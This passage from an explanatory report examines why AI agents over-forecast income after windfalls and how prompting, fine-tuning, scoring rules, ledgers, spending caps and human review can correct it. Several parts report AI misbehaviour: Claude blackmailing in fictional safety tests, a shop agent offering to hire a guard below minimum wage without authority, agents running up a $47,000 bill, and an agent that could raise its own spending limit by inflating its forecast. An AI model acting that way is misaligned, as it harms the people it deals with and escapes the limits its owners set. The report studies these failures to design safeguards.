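Asking for the forecast early creates a different problem, because the answer becomes part of the text the model plans from. Okcu and colleagues tested the effect of such text by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. Even when the model had been at least 95% sure of its first choice, it switched in 62.5% of cases. An agent's plan may therefore match its forecast only because it has just written the forecast down. Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and then the decision in a single reply, so the format may have produced some of the consistency they found.

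Yamin and colleagues avoided this by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They gave models medical cases and found that, in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the models' decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that their stated probabilities lacked. The gap was small for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, where taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

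Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by asking nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, including games of Werewolf and patients who might have kidney disease. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models often changed their decision when the same choice was reworded.

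In separate conversations, however, the copy of the shop's agent that makes the forecast may expect something different from the copy that makes the plan. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between those lines of reasoning. Researchers who separate the two tasks should therefore compare group averages instead of matching individual copies.

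*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that confidence affects decisions, because the researchers changed confidence directly. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, factual questions that it could answer or decline. It declined 66.5% of the questions when they shifted its internal activity towards low confidence, and 7% when they shifted it towards high confidence. In all four models they tested, stated confidence also helped to predict which questions a model would decline.

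For the shop, researchers could use the simpler method of editing the agent's text. After a copy forecasts $1,100 a week, they could change the figure to $100 before it plans. If the agent still signs the lease, the written forecast probably wasn't the reason. If it doesn't sign, the written figure matters, but the agent might still plan differently when nobody has asked for a forecast. Researchers could check this with the copies that write their plans first.

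## Correcting the forecast by prompting and training

If an agent forecasts too much income after a gift even when it has the payer's note, its owner can try to correct the model itself. The easiest way is to add a sentence to its instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of the wanted behaviour, takes more work. Gao and colleagues tried both on Qwen3-32B, using the artificial series and stock returns on which the model had overreacted.

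### Two added instructions

The first instruction was "You are a sophisticated rational investor." It made almost no difference to *b*, the slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions, which is negative when a forecaster overreacts. It made the model's stock forecasts slightly worse, raising the weight on the latest month's return from 0.394 to 0.430.

The second instruction defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. This cut the weight on the latest month's return to 0.234 and roughly halved *b* on the artificial series with a persistence of 0.8.

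| True persistence | *b* with no added instruction | *b* as a "rational investor" | *b* with the warning | *b* after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

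For a gift, which has a persistence of 0, the warning hardly changed *b*. But *b* can miss an improvement, because it depends only on how the model's one-step and two-step forecasts compare with each other. If the warning had made the model halve every forecast, its errors would have shrunk and *b* would have stayed the same. If the forecasts at the two horizons were unrelated, the share of variation that the regression explains suggests that the warning cut the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts from roughly 20 to roughly 16. This is an improvement, but the model should have forecast zero every time.

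Bini and colleagues had slightly more success with a similar sentence, which told twelve older models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility. The share of rational answers to questions about beliefs rose by 3.3 percentage points, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no benefit, and adding a summary of well-known human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. They tried these longer instructions only on three questions about attitudes to risk, so the results may not apply to forecasts. Still, describing the process behind a series had also made their models' one-step forecasts worse, so a long explanation of windfalls could do the same.

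All these instructions are general advice. Unlike a note that says "a one-time thank-you", they don't tell the model how long a particular jump will last.

### Fine-tuning on correct forecasts

For the artificial series, Gao and colleagues generated 128 new series at each of the six levels of persistence, which gave them about 30,000 training examples. Each example paired a list of past values with the best possible forecasts, which were conditional expectations, the average of all the values that could come next given the series so far. With persistence ρ, the forecast is ρ times the latest value one step ahead and ρ² times the latest value two steps ahead. If the latest value is 50 and ρ is 0.2, the correct forecasts are 10 and 2. The shocks had a standard deviation of 20, so the actual next value might have been 35 or −20. Training on actual values would therefore have given the model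 much noisier targets.

Retraining all 32 billion of the model's weights would have been expensive and might have damaged its other abilities. Gao and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A language model does much of its work by multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by large tables of weights. For a table *W*, LoRA changes the calculation to

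output = *Wx* + *BAx*

*W* stays fixed. The table *A* compresses *x* into a much shorter list, and *B* expands that list back to full length. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights. If the short list has 16 numbers, *A* and *B* together hold 160,000, or 0.6% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W*, and the model runs as fast as before. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars, but it requires access to the model's weights, which an owner who rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have.

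Gao and colleagues then tested the tuned model on series outside its training data and found that *b* was statistically indistinguishable from zero at every level of persistence. The table compares the standard deviations of the tuned model's forecasts with those of the best forecasts, which shows more directly what the model learned.

| True persistence | One step ahead: best | One step ahead: tuned | Two steps ahead: best | Two steps ahead: tuned | Tuned model's average two-step forecast |
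|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 3.1 |

Training greatly improved the one-step-ahead forecasts. At a persistence of 0, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9 before training, and at least half of them were within one unit of zero afterwards.

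The tuned model was much less accurate two steps ahead. At a persistence of 0, the right answer was always 0, but its forecasts averaged 6.0 and half of them were above 10. Before training, the average had been 3.0. Training still reduced the root-mean-square error from 21.4 to 13.5, because the forecasts became less scattered. But an average error of 6 is 0.3 standard deviations of the series, which for the shop would mean expecting $9 a week too much.

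The scattered two-step forecasts also make *b* look better than it should. When they are much more scattered than the one-step forecasts, they cause most of the revisions, and their scatter has nothing to do with the error in the final forecast. With a persistence of 0, unrelated random forecasts with the tuned model's spreads would give

*b* = −4.0² ÷ (4.0² + 12.1²) = −0.10

The tuned model's *b* was −0.073. If its two-step forecasts had been random but as tightly grouped as its one-step forecasts, *b* would have been −0.5, and the model would have appeared to overreact as much as it did before training. A *b* near zero is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning fixed the longer forecast. An agent deciding on a 50-week lease needs a far longer forecast than the one- and two-step forecasts Gao and colleagues tested.

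### Overcorrection on stock returns

Nobody knows the true expected return on a stock, so for the second test Gao and colleagues trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. They used returns from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested the model on returns from 2016 to 2024.

Fine-tuning made the model predict that returns would reverse rather than continue. Its weight on the latest month's return went from 0.394 to −0.120. Actual returns also tended to reverse, but with a weight of only −0.048, so the tuned model predicted a reversal two and a half times as large as the real one. Its weight lies just outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual weight. The model may have learned a reversal that was stronger in 2001 to 2011 and had since weakened. An agent trained on old sales records could make the same kind of mistake.

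The tuned model also became too optimistic. It forecast an average return of 2.9% a month, compared with an actual average of 1.1%. Compounded over a year, that is 41% instead of 14%. Before tuning, the model's average forecast had been 1.1%, so training made the average forecast worse even though it improved how the model reacted to news. A shop's agent trained this way might correctly ignore a one-off gift and still overestimate its income every week.

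Even so, the tuned forecasts were more useful for comparing stocks. Before training, a forecast one point higher went with an actual return about 0.07 points lower. After training, the return was about 0.14 points higher. With perfect calibration, it would be one point higher.

### A simulated household after training

Wang and Liu also used LoRA, on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, to correct the forecasts of their simulated households and chief executives. The old forecast was again 3% in every trial. They wrote 1,000 training examples using a rule that weights the old forecast at 0.4, news about the household or company at 0.4, and national news at 0.2.

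After fine-tuning, the model's weight on its own news in the household role fell from 1.02 to 0.42, and its weight on national news fell from 0.62 to 0.22, both close to the targets. But its weight on the old forecast rose to 0.95, so the three weights added up to about 1.6 instead of 1. Wang and Liu conclude that fine-tuning reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The answers suggest another explanation. The table compares them with the stated rule and with a second rule, which keeps the whole old forecast and adds 0.4 times the model's own news and 0.2 times the national news.

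| Own news, national news | Stated rule | Rule that adds the news | Tuned model as a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5%, +5% | 4.2% | 6% | 6.0% |
| +5%, −5% | 2.2% | 4% | 4.0% |
| −5%, +5% | 0.2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| −5%, −5% | −1.8% | 0% | −0.5% |

In each of the first three cases, the tuned model gave the same answer in all 30 trials, and that answer matches the second rule. The training examples may therefore have followed that rule by mistake, in which case the model learned most of its remaining "bias" from them. The results for the chief executive's role are harder to use because the untrained model's averages and standard deviations are identical to those reported for Gemini 1.5 Flash in the main experiment, so somebody may have copied the wrong column.

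If that explanation is right, training successfully taught the model the wrong thing. A developer therefore has to be sure of the right forecast before fine-tuning an agent to produce it.

### Training on scored forecasts

A developer who doesn't know the right forecast can let events supply the answer. The model states a probability, such as the chance that the shop's income will average more than $600 a week over the next ten weeks, and the developer scores it once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the average score is

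(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Lower scores are better, and the average score is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by giving the probability its evidence supports. If one jump in ten lasts, a forecast of 10% gets an average score of 0.09, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward based only on whether the answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that such rewards treat a confident error the same as a tentative one, so they can make calibration worse while accuracy improves. Adding a Brier term to the reward favours answers whose stated confidence is accurate. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained on a scoring rule had a better Brier score and smaller calibration errors than the original model. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often.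 A similar shift would help an agent whose windfalls nearly always fade, but could make it slow to recognise one that lasts.

The main difficulty is the delay before a forecast can be scored. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment in which agents search for evidence on open questions and receive their Brier score only after the event. An agent asked about the next ten weeks would wait ten weeks for a single score. One shop may also have only a few large jumps in a year, so a developer would need to pool the records of many shops.

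Xu and colleagues also warn that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some set-ups, teach a model to repeat the base rate. Such a model would assign every jump a 10% chance of lasting. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.09, without needing to read the payer's note. A model that used the notes to tell gifts from new demand could score close to zero.

### Correcting forecasts after the fact

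Another option is to adjust the model's forecasts without changing the model. The adjustment can be as simple as a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. This also works on closed models, since all it needs from the model is its forecasts.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared several corrections on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. One was Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers. Another used a separate language model with a billion weights, trained on outcomes and human forecasts, which revised the first forecast given the question. They also tested a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on scored outcomes. They then tested all of these methods on questions from a different market, Kalshi. The table gives the Brier scores for Qwen3-32B.

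| Forecaster | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Original model with Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Model trained on scored outcomes | 0.137 | 0.258 |
| Original model corrected by the small model | 0.133 | 0.228 |

On the first set of questions, every method improved the forecasts. On Kalshi, the small model's corrections still helped, but Platt scaling and the trained model did worse than the original, and worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). Further training can also help on new questions, as a smaller Qwen model trained on outcomes scored 0.244 on Kalshi, compared with 0.258 for its original.

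A fixed formula would lower the shop agent's correct forecasts along with its inflated ones. Suppose the owner notices that after past jumps the agent raised its forecast four times as much as it should have, and decides to divide every increase by four. If the agent starts from a forecast of $100 a week and raises it to $500 after a gift, the formula lowers that to $200. But if the agent correctly forecasts $1,100 after a lasting rise, the formula lowers that to $350. Dai and colleagues make the general point that simple rescaling can't improve how a model ranks events, so if the agent can't tell gifts from new demand, a formula like this won't separate them either.

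### From artificial series to an agent's accounts

It isn't clear whether training a model on artificial series would improve its forecasts when it runs a business. Gao and colleagues tested on new series, but these followed the same rule as the training series, with the same six levels of persistence, a constant term of zero, and shocks of the same typical size. A shop's income may differ in any of these respects.

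The most important detail is that the long-run average of the series was zero. When persistence was low, the tuned model learned to forecast values near zero, so it may have learned to return to the average or simply to return to zero. After the $1,100 week, a model that returns to the average would forecast about $100, while one that returns to zero would forecast $0. Researchers could easily find out which it learned by adding 100 to every number in the test series and checking whether the forecasts rise by 100.

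Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tried to train Claude not to take harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional tests (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But training on situations close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

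A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, generalized better. Training on these examples produced the same improvement on the original tests with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues credit the explanations and the variety of the training material. They also found that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which was no longer enough once the model acted as an agent.

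Income forecasting may transfer more easily than ethics, since it usually has a right answer. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, but their results are a good reason to test a tuned forecaster on more than the kind of series it was trained on. A fairer test would put the model in charge of a simulated shop, with payments, notes and tools, and ask it for a forecast after gifts, bursts of demand and lasting rises. Training examples could vary in the same way and explain each forecast, such as by noting that one buyer had paid the extra $1,000 and called it a gift.

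### The risk of ignoring real growth

Fine-tuning on the artificial series could also make an agent too cautious. Shocks eventually fade at five of the six levels of persistence and last only at the sixth, where persistence is 1. No series has steady growth or a stable average that suddenly moves to a new level, so the training data contains few examples of a small shop becoming a larger one.

Suppose training lowers an agent's gain, the share of each surprise that it adds to its forecast, from 0.4 to 0.1. After the $1,000 gift, its forecast for the next week is $100 too high instead of $400, which makes an oversized 50-week lease less likely. But if demand has permanently risen by $1,000 a week, the agent closes only a tenth of the gap between its forecast and actual demand each week. Over the next 50 weeks, its forecasts fall short by a total of about $9,000, compared with $1,500 at the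 old gain. If it orders stock to match its forecasts, it will turn away customers for months.

Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3 in the demand-forecasting experiment, already react too little to lasting changes. Training them on series that always return to their average could make them react even less.

A developer can reduce the risk by including lasting rises in the training examples about as often as they occur in real shops. The examples should also show the model raising its forecast quickly when a second $1,100 week follows the first. Tests should report errors after gifts and after lasting rises separately, because if nine jumps in ten fade, a model that ignores every jump would be right 90% of the time but miss every lasting increase in demand.

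## Ledgers, forecasting tools and spending rules

An owner who can't retrain an agent's model can change the scaffold instead. A ledger that records why each payment arrived gives the agent context it lacked, and a statistical tool can replace a miscalibrated forecast. A spending limit caps the damage from a bad forecast or a mistaken goal, though it corrects neither. Researchers have tested better information and spending limits on agents that manage stock or computing, but they apparently haven't tested how these measures affect an income forecast after a windfall.

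### Records of payments and orders

A useful ledger needs more than a date and an amount. For the $1,100 week, it could look like this.

| Amount | Payer | Reason | Owed in return | Expected to recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Regular customers | Ordinary sales | Nothing | Yes |
| $1,000 | One donor | "A one-time thank-you" | Nothing | No |

The scaffold can then add up the recurring entries and show the agent a regular income of $100 a week. The last column should allow "unknown", because a bulk order from a new customer may or may not lead to another. A miscalibrated model that fills in that column itself may mark a gift as recurring, so the ledger should also keep the payer's own words for someone to check.

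Anthropic improved its shopkeeper's records in the second phase of its office experiment. The agent got a customer database, a reminder tool and an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. When someone asked for a new product, it now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

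It's impossible to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic also moved the shop to newer models, improved the instructions and kept adjusting the set-up throughout. The customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The changes dealt mainly with prices and costs, so an agent that can see what it paid for a metal cube is less likely to sell it at a loss but may still order far too many.

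A record of past orders should help an agent avoid buying the same thing twice, as the Stockholm café's agent did. But the agent also has to use the record, and the Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents in the typhoon experiment gave little weight to goods already on the way. Joo and colleagues suggest testing a prompt that combines stock and orders into one figure:

inventory position = stock on hand − unfilled orders + goods on the way

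A shop with 12 units in stock, 14 on the way and 2 owed to customers has an inventory position of 24. If its target is 20, it doesn't need to order. A scaffold could track money the same way, so that an agent with $1,100 in the bank and $1,000 in unpaid orders would see that it has $100 left to spend.

Information from other companies can help a supplier judge whether a large order reflects a lasting rise in demand. Long and colleagues added a coordinator that told all four companies in their simulated supply chain what customers had bought that week. Costs fell by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how it varied cut costs by 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older model. More advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's figure alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made orders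 swing more.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from sharing data on stock. In a similar game with four models, the average variance of orders fell for every model when the agents could see one another's stock and unfilled orders, for example from 39 to 20 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31 to 14 for GPT-5. The two studies used different models and instructions, and Jiang and colleagues measured swings in orders, while Long and colleagues mostly measured costs. An owner who wants to add information to an agent's prompt should therefore test it on that agent's model.

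### Forecasts from a statistical tool

A smoothing rule always gives the same forecast for the same figures, so it removes chance variation as well as the model's miscalibration. The scaffold should send figures straight from the ledger to the forecasting tool so that the agent can't enter a windfall as normal income.

Simple rules have done well in supply-chain simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested one that set each company's target stock from its recent average sales. Order swings did not grow by a statistically significant amount along the chain under this rule, but they clearly grew with teams of language models, even though customer demand had a known and stable distribution.

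A badly set formula can overreact too. Joo and colleagues ran their benchmark rule on 1,000 series of customer demand. The supply chain cost about 594 when the port stayed open and 709 when it closed. Raising the importer's target stock by the full expected shortage increased the average cost by 0.9. Raising it by half the shortage reduced the cost by 6.3, and raising it by four times the shortage increased the cost by 110.9. The full increase did poorly partly because the factory couldn't fill the extra orders at once.

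A language model can read a payer's note and a smoothing rule can't, so the model could estimate the chance that the extra $1,000 a week will continue, and the tool could turn that estimate into a forecast. A chance of one in ten gives a forecast of $200 a week, and a chance of one in two gives $600. The tool will calculate correctly even if the model's estimate is wrong, so someone still needs to check the estimates against what happened after earlier jumps. Joo and colleagues compared agents to formulas but didn't test this combination.

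### Limits on spending

Long and colleagues also gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. Average costs fell by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick 17B, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already had the lowest costs. In a later test, a cap equal to twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The cap also roughly halved the variation between runs. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer had not done this. Fine-tuning the model on costs across the whole chain reduced its average cost by 40%, but unlike a cap, it requires access to the model's weights.

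Long and colleagues warn that a tight cap can stop an agent from responding to a real change in demand. In their own game, customers bought 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on, or 184 over the 25 weeks, so a cap at twice total demand allowed 368 units. The researchers could set this cap because they knew in advance that demand would double. An owner who expected demand to stay at 4 a week would have set the cap at 200, which would have left almost no room to build up stock.

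Limits on computing can prevent very large bills. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. They had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 problems, once with limits and once without. With limits, a pair could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and its prompts showed how much it had used. Without them, it could use any number of tokens and up to six rounds.

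The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The number of problems solved fell from 42 of 70 (60.0%) to 37 (52.9%). That drop could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The 50,000-token cap itself may have contributed little to the saving. With the limits in place, the standard deviation of token use was only about 3,200, so most runs must have stayed far below the cap. Most of the saving may have come from the smaller number of rounds or the reminders about the budget, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

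Ye and Tan's software can stop an agent only between calls to the model, because it can't count the tokens until a call ends. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. A long contract can get past a spending limit in a similar way. If the shop's agent may spend $120 a week, a 50-week lease at $100 a week appears to fit. To prevent this, the scaffold should count the full $5,000 against the agent's limit on the day the agent signs the lease.

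A limit can also tighten gradually. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes software that sends each request to one of several language models and keeps the average cost per request below a ceiling. It smooths recent costs with a gain of 0.05 and uses the result to adjust a penalty on expensive models:

new penalty = old penalty + 0.05 × (smoothed cost ÷ ceiling − 1)

If the smoothed cost is 20% above the ceiling, the penalty rises by 0.01 with every request until spending falls. In tests on 1,824 prompts, the software kept spending within 0.4% of the budget. When the quality of one model dropped, a similar system without this control spent up to 6.9 times its cost target. The owner sets the ceiling, so a gift of computing credits wouldn't raise it.

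### Review by another agent or a person

A reviewer can catch an agent's bad forecast or mistaken goal only if it doesn't share the fault. Suppose an agent proposes an unaffordable lease after 30% of gifts. A reviewer that independently misses 30% of these leases would let the agent sign one after 9% of gifts. A reviewer with the same fault would approve nearly all of them, so the rate would stay close to 30%.

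The manager in Anthropic's shop was closer to the second case. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same deficiencies. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The number of items given away fell by half after the manager arrived, so it may have done some good, but Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money in spite of it.

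People stopped some of the mistakes that the agents missed. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper asked a member of staff to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed off when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Wages are a lasting cost, so an agent that hired someone after a windfall could do real damage. The shopkeeper also had to go through a person to pay for each purchase. The shop's better results therefore came from agents working under human control.

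Reviewing every purchase takes a lot of time, so an owner could review only commitments that last longer than a few weeks. The reviewer should make its own income forecast from the ledger before it sees the agent's plan. Otherwise it may accept the agent's figure, much as copies of coding models became too confident after seeing plausible finished code.

### Temporary revenue in government budgets

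Governments face the same problem as the shop when a boom raises tax revenue. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially over longer horizons and when the economy was above its long-run trend.

| Years ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance, % of GDP | Added overestimate for each 1% that GDP is above trend |
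|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.29 |

In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses totaling nearly $5 trillion over ten years. The forecast helped it win support for long-term tax cuts and spending increases, but the ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

Part of the problem seems to be overextrapolation, since governments expected booms to last longer than they did. Frankel concludes that governments were also too optimistic in slumps, expecting them to end sooner than they did. A forecaster who extended recent figures would be too pessimistic in a slump, so this result suggests wishful thinking, which is closer to a mistaken goal than to miscalibration. The evidence on slumps is weaker, though, because across all 33 countries the gap between GDP and its trend explained the forecast errors better when gaps below trend were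 counted as negative than when only the size of the gap was counted.

A limit on deficits didn't solve the problem. Countries that use the euro have to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts were even more biased in booms than those of other countries. Frankel argues that governments met the target by changing their forecasts instead of their policies. Similarly, an agent whose spending limit is a share of its expected income could raise the limit just by raising its forecast. The limit should therefore depend on money the agent has already received, or on a forecast that it can't edit.

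In Chile, independent panels of experts are responsible for the government's long-run budget estimates, rather than the people who want to spend the money. The government depends heavily on revenue from copper, whose price swings widely. Since 2000 it has followed a structural budget rule, which separates lasting revenue from temporary revenue. In *A Solution to Overoptimistic Forecasts and Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011), Frankel explains that the panels provide the two key estimates, the trend in national output and the price of copper over ten years. If copper sold for $4 a pound and the panel put the long-run price at $2.50, the government would treat revenue from the other $1.50 as temporary.

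When copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, Chile saved most of the extra revenue, so it could afford to support its economy in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Frankel finds no optimistic bias in Chile's budget forecasts, but his record begins in 1977, before the independent panels existed, so they can't explain all of that result. Budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were also, if anything, too pessimistic on average. Chile's experience is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of independent forecasting.

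### Slow release from a separate account

Universities avoid much of the forecasting problem by treating a large gain as wealth. They add it to an endowment and spend a small share of the total each year. Yale University's *Financial Report 2024–2025* (2025) gives its formula, which leaves out adjustments for inflation and taxes:

this year's spending = 0.8 × last year's spending + 0.2 × 5.25% × endowment value at the start of last year

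After these adjustments, the result has to stay between 4.0% and 6.5% of the endowment's inflation-adjusted value. Suppose the endowment gains $1 billion and keeps it. At 5.25%, Yale can eventually spend another $52.5 million a year. Under the formula, the gain makes annual spending only $10.5 million higher than it would otherwise have been in the first year the formula counts it, $18.9 million higher in the second and $25.6 million higher in the third.

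Yale's investments returned 40.2% in the year to June 2021. The endowment's value then stayed roughly flat for several years, but spending kept rising as the formula gradually adjusted to the windfall. Spending went from 3.8% of the endowment in 2022 to 5.1%, or $2.1 billion, in 2025. The formula did not require anyone to predict whether a 40% return would happen again.

Yale wants its endowment to last forever, but the agent has only 50 weeks left, so the shop can't copy the 5.25%. The scaffold could instead put the $1,000 in a separate account and, each week, release the balance divided by the number of weeks remaining. That gives $20 in the first week ($1,000 ÷ 50) and $20 in the second ($980 ÷ 49). If the agent must withdraw $200 for a repair after ten weeks, the balance falls from $800 to $600, and the weekly release falls to $15. The ledger should record each release as a transfer so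 that the agent doesn't count the money as new income.

A separate account helps under all three explanations, because an agent with a bad forecast, a reckless goal or no note from the payer can't quickly spend money it can't reach. It could still commit to future payments, so the account works only alongside a limit on contracts. Unlike universities, which can rewrite their spending rules and sometimes do, the agent shouldn't be able to change its own.

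### Three policies for the $1,100 week

To compare these approaches, suppose the shop's ordinary $100 a week just covers its ordinary costs. To make $100 in extra sales, it must first spend $60 on stock and storage, which leaves a profit of $40. Any extra stock that doesn't sell is worthless. The agent can add to its contracts at any time, but each one runs until the end of the 50 weeks.

An agent that plans on its latest income prepares for an extra $1,000 in sales each week and signs contracts for $600 a week. One that uses a smoothed forecast with a gain of 0.1 prepares for an extra $100 at first, signs contracts for $60 a week, and signs more as its forecast rises. The third puts the extra $1,000 in a separate account and spends $20 of it a week on things the owner wants anyway. It buys no extra stock until the capped cumulative-sum test confirms a rise, which takes two more weeks at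 $1,100.

| Policy | Cost of unsold stock after a gift | Shortfall after a gift | Extra profit after a lasting rise | Profit lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the latest income | $30,000 | $29,000 | $20,000 | none |
| Spend a smoothed forecast | $3,000 | $2,000 | $16,400 | $3,600 |
| Release slowly and confirm | none | none | $19,200 | $800 |

After a gift, the first agent runs out of money in the second week and the second agent in the 17th. The third agent has no shortfall. If the rise is real, the third agent also earns more than the second, because it responds fully once the rise is confirmed, while the second agent's smoothed forecast takes months to catch up.

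The test's advantage over smoothing depends on the size of the rise. If demand rose by only $30 a week, the test would take about ten weeks to detect the change, and the shop would miss about $300 in sales. An agent that used smoothing with a gain of 0.1 would miss about $270.

When the rise is real, caution costs the business $800, and each extra week of waiting would add $400. Ten weeks would cost $4,000, plus any customers who went elsewhere. Sometimes an agent can't wait at all. In the typhoon experiment, the importer had to send its orders within two days of the first warning to get them through the port before it closed. The updated forecast came too late to help it build up stock.

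Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mainly on how easily the agent can cancel its contracts. With 50-week contracts, signing at once risks $30,000 to gain $800. It pays on average only if the chance of a lasting rise is above

30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 800) = 97%

If the agent can cancel every week, it wastes only $600 after a gift, and the threshold drops to 43%. When one jump in ten lasts, the agent should therefore wait whether or not it can cancel, but a mistake does far less harm if it can.

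The comparison also assumes that the agent can see the extra demand. A shop with only $100 worth of stock can take in only $100, however many people want to buy, so its income would never show the rise. The ledger therefore needs to record requests that the shop couldn't fill, or the agent needs to order a small test batch.

Confirmation also cannot rule out a busy spell that ends later. Suppose demand stays high for ten weeks after the windfall and then returns to normal. The cautious agent signs contracts at the start of the third week, earns $3,200 over the next eight weeks, and then wastes $24,000 on stock that nobody buys. If the owner had limited contracts to four weeks at a time, the agent would have wasted only $2,400 and made a net gain of $800.
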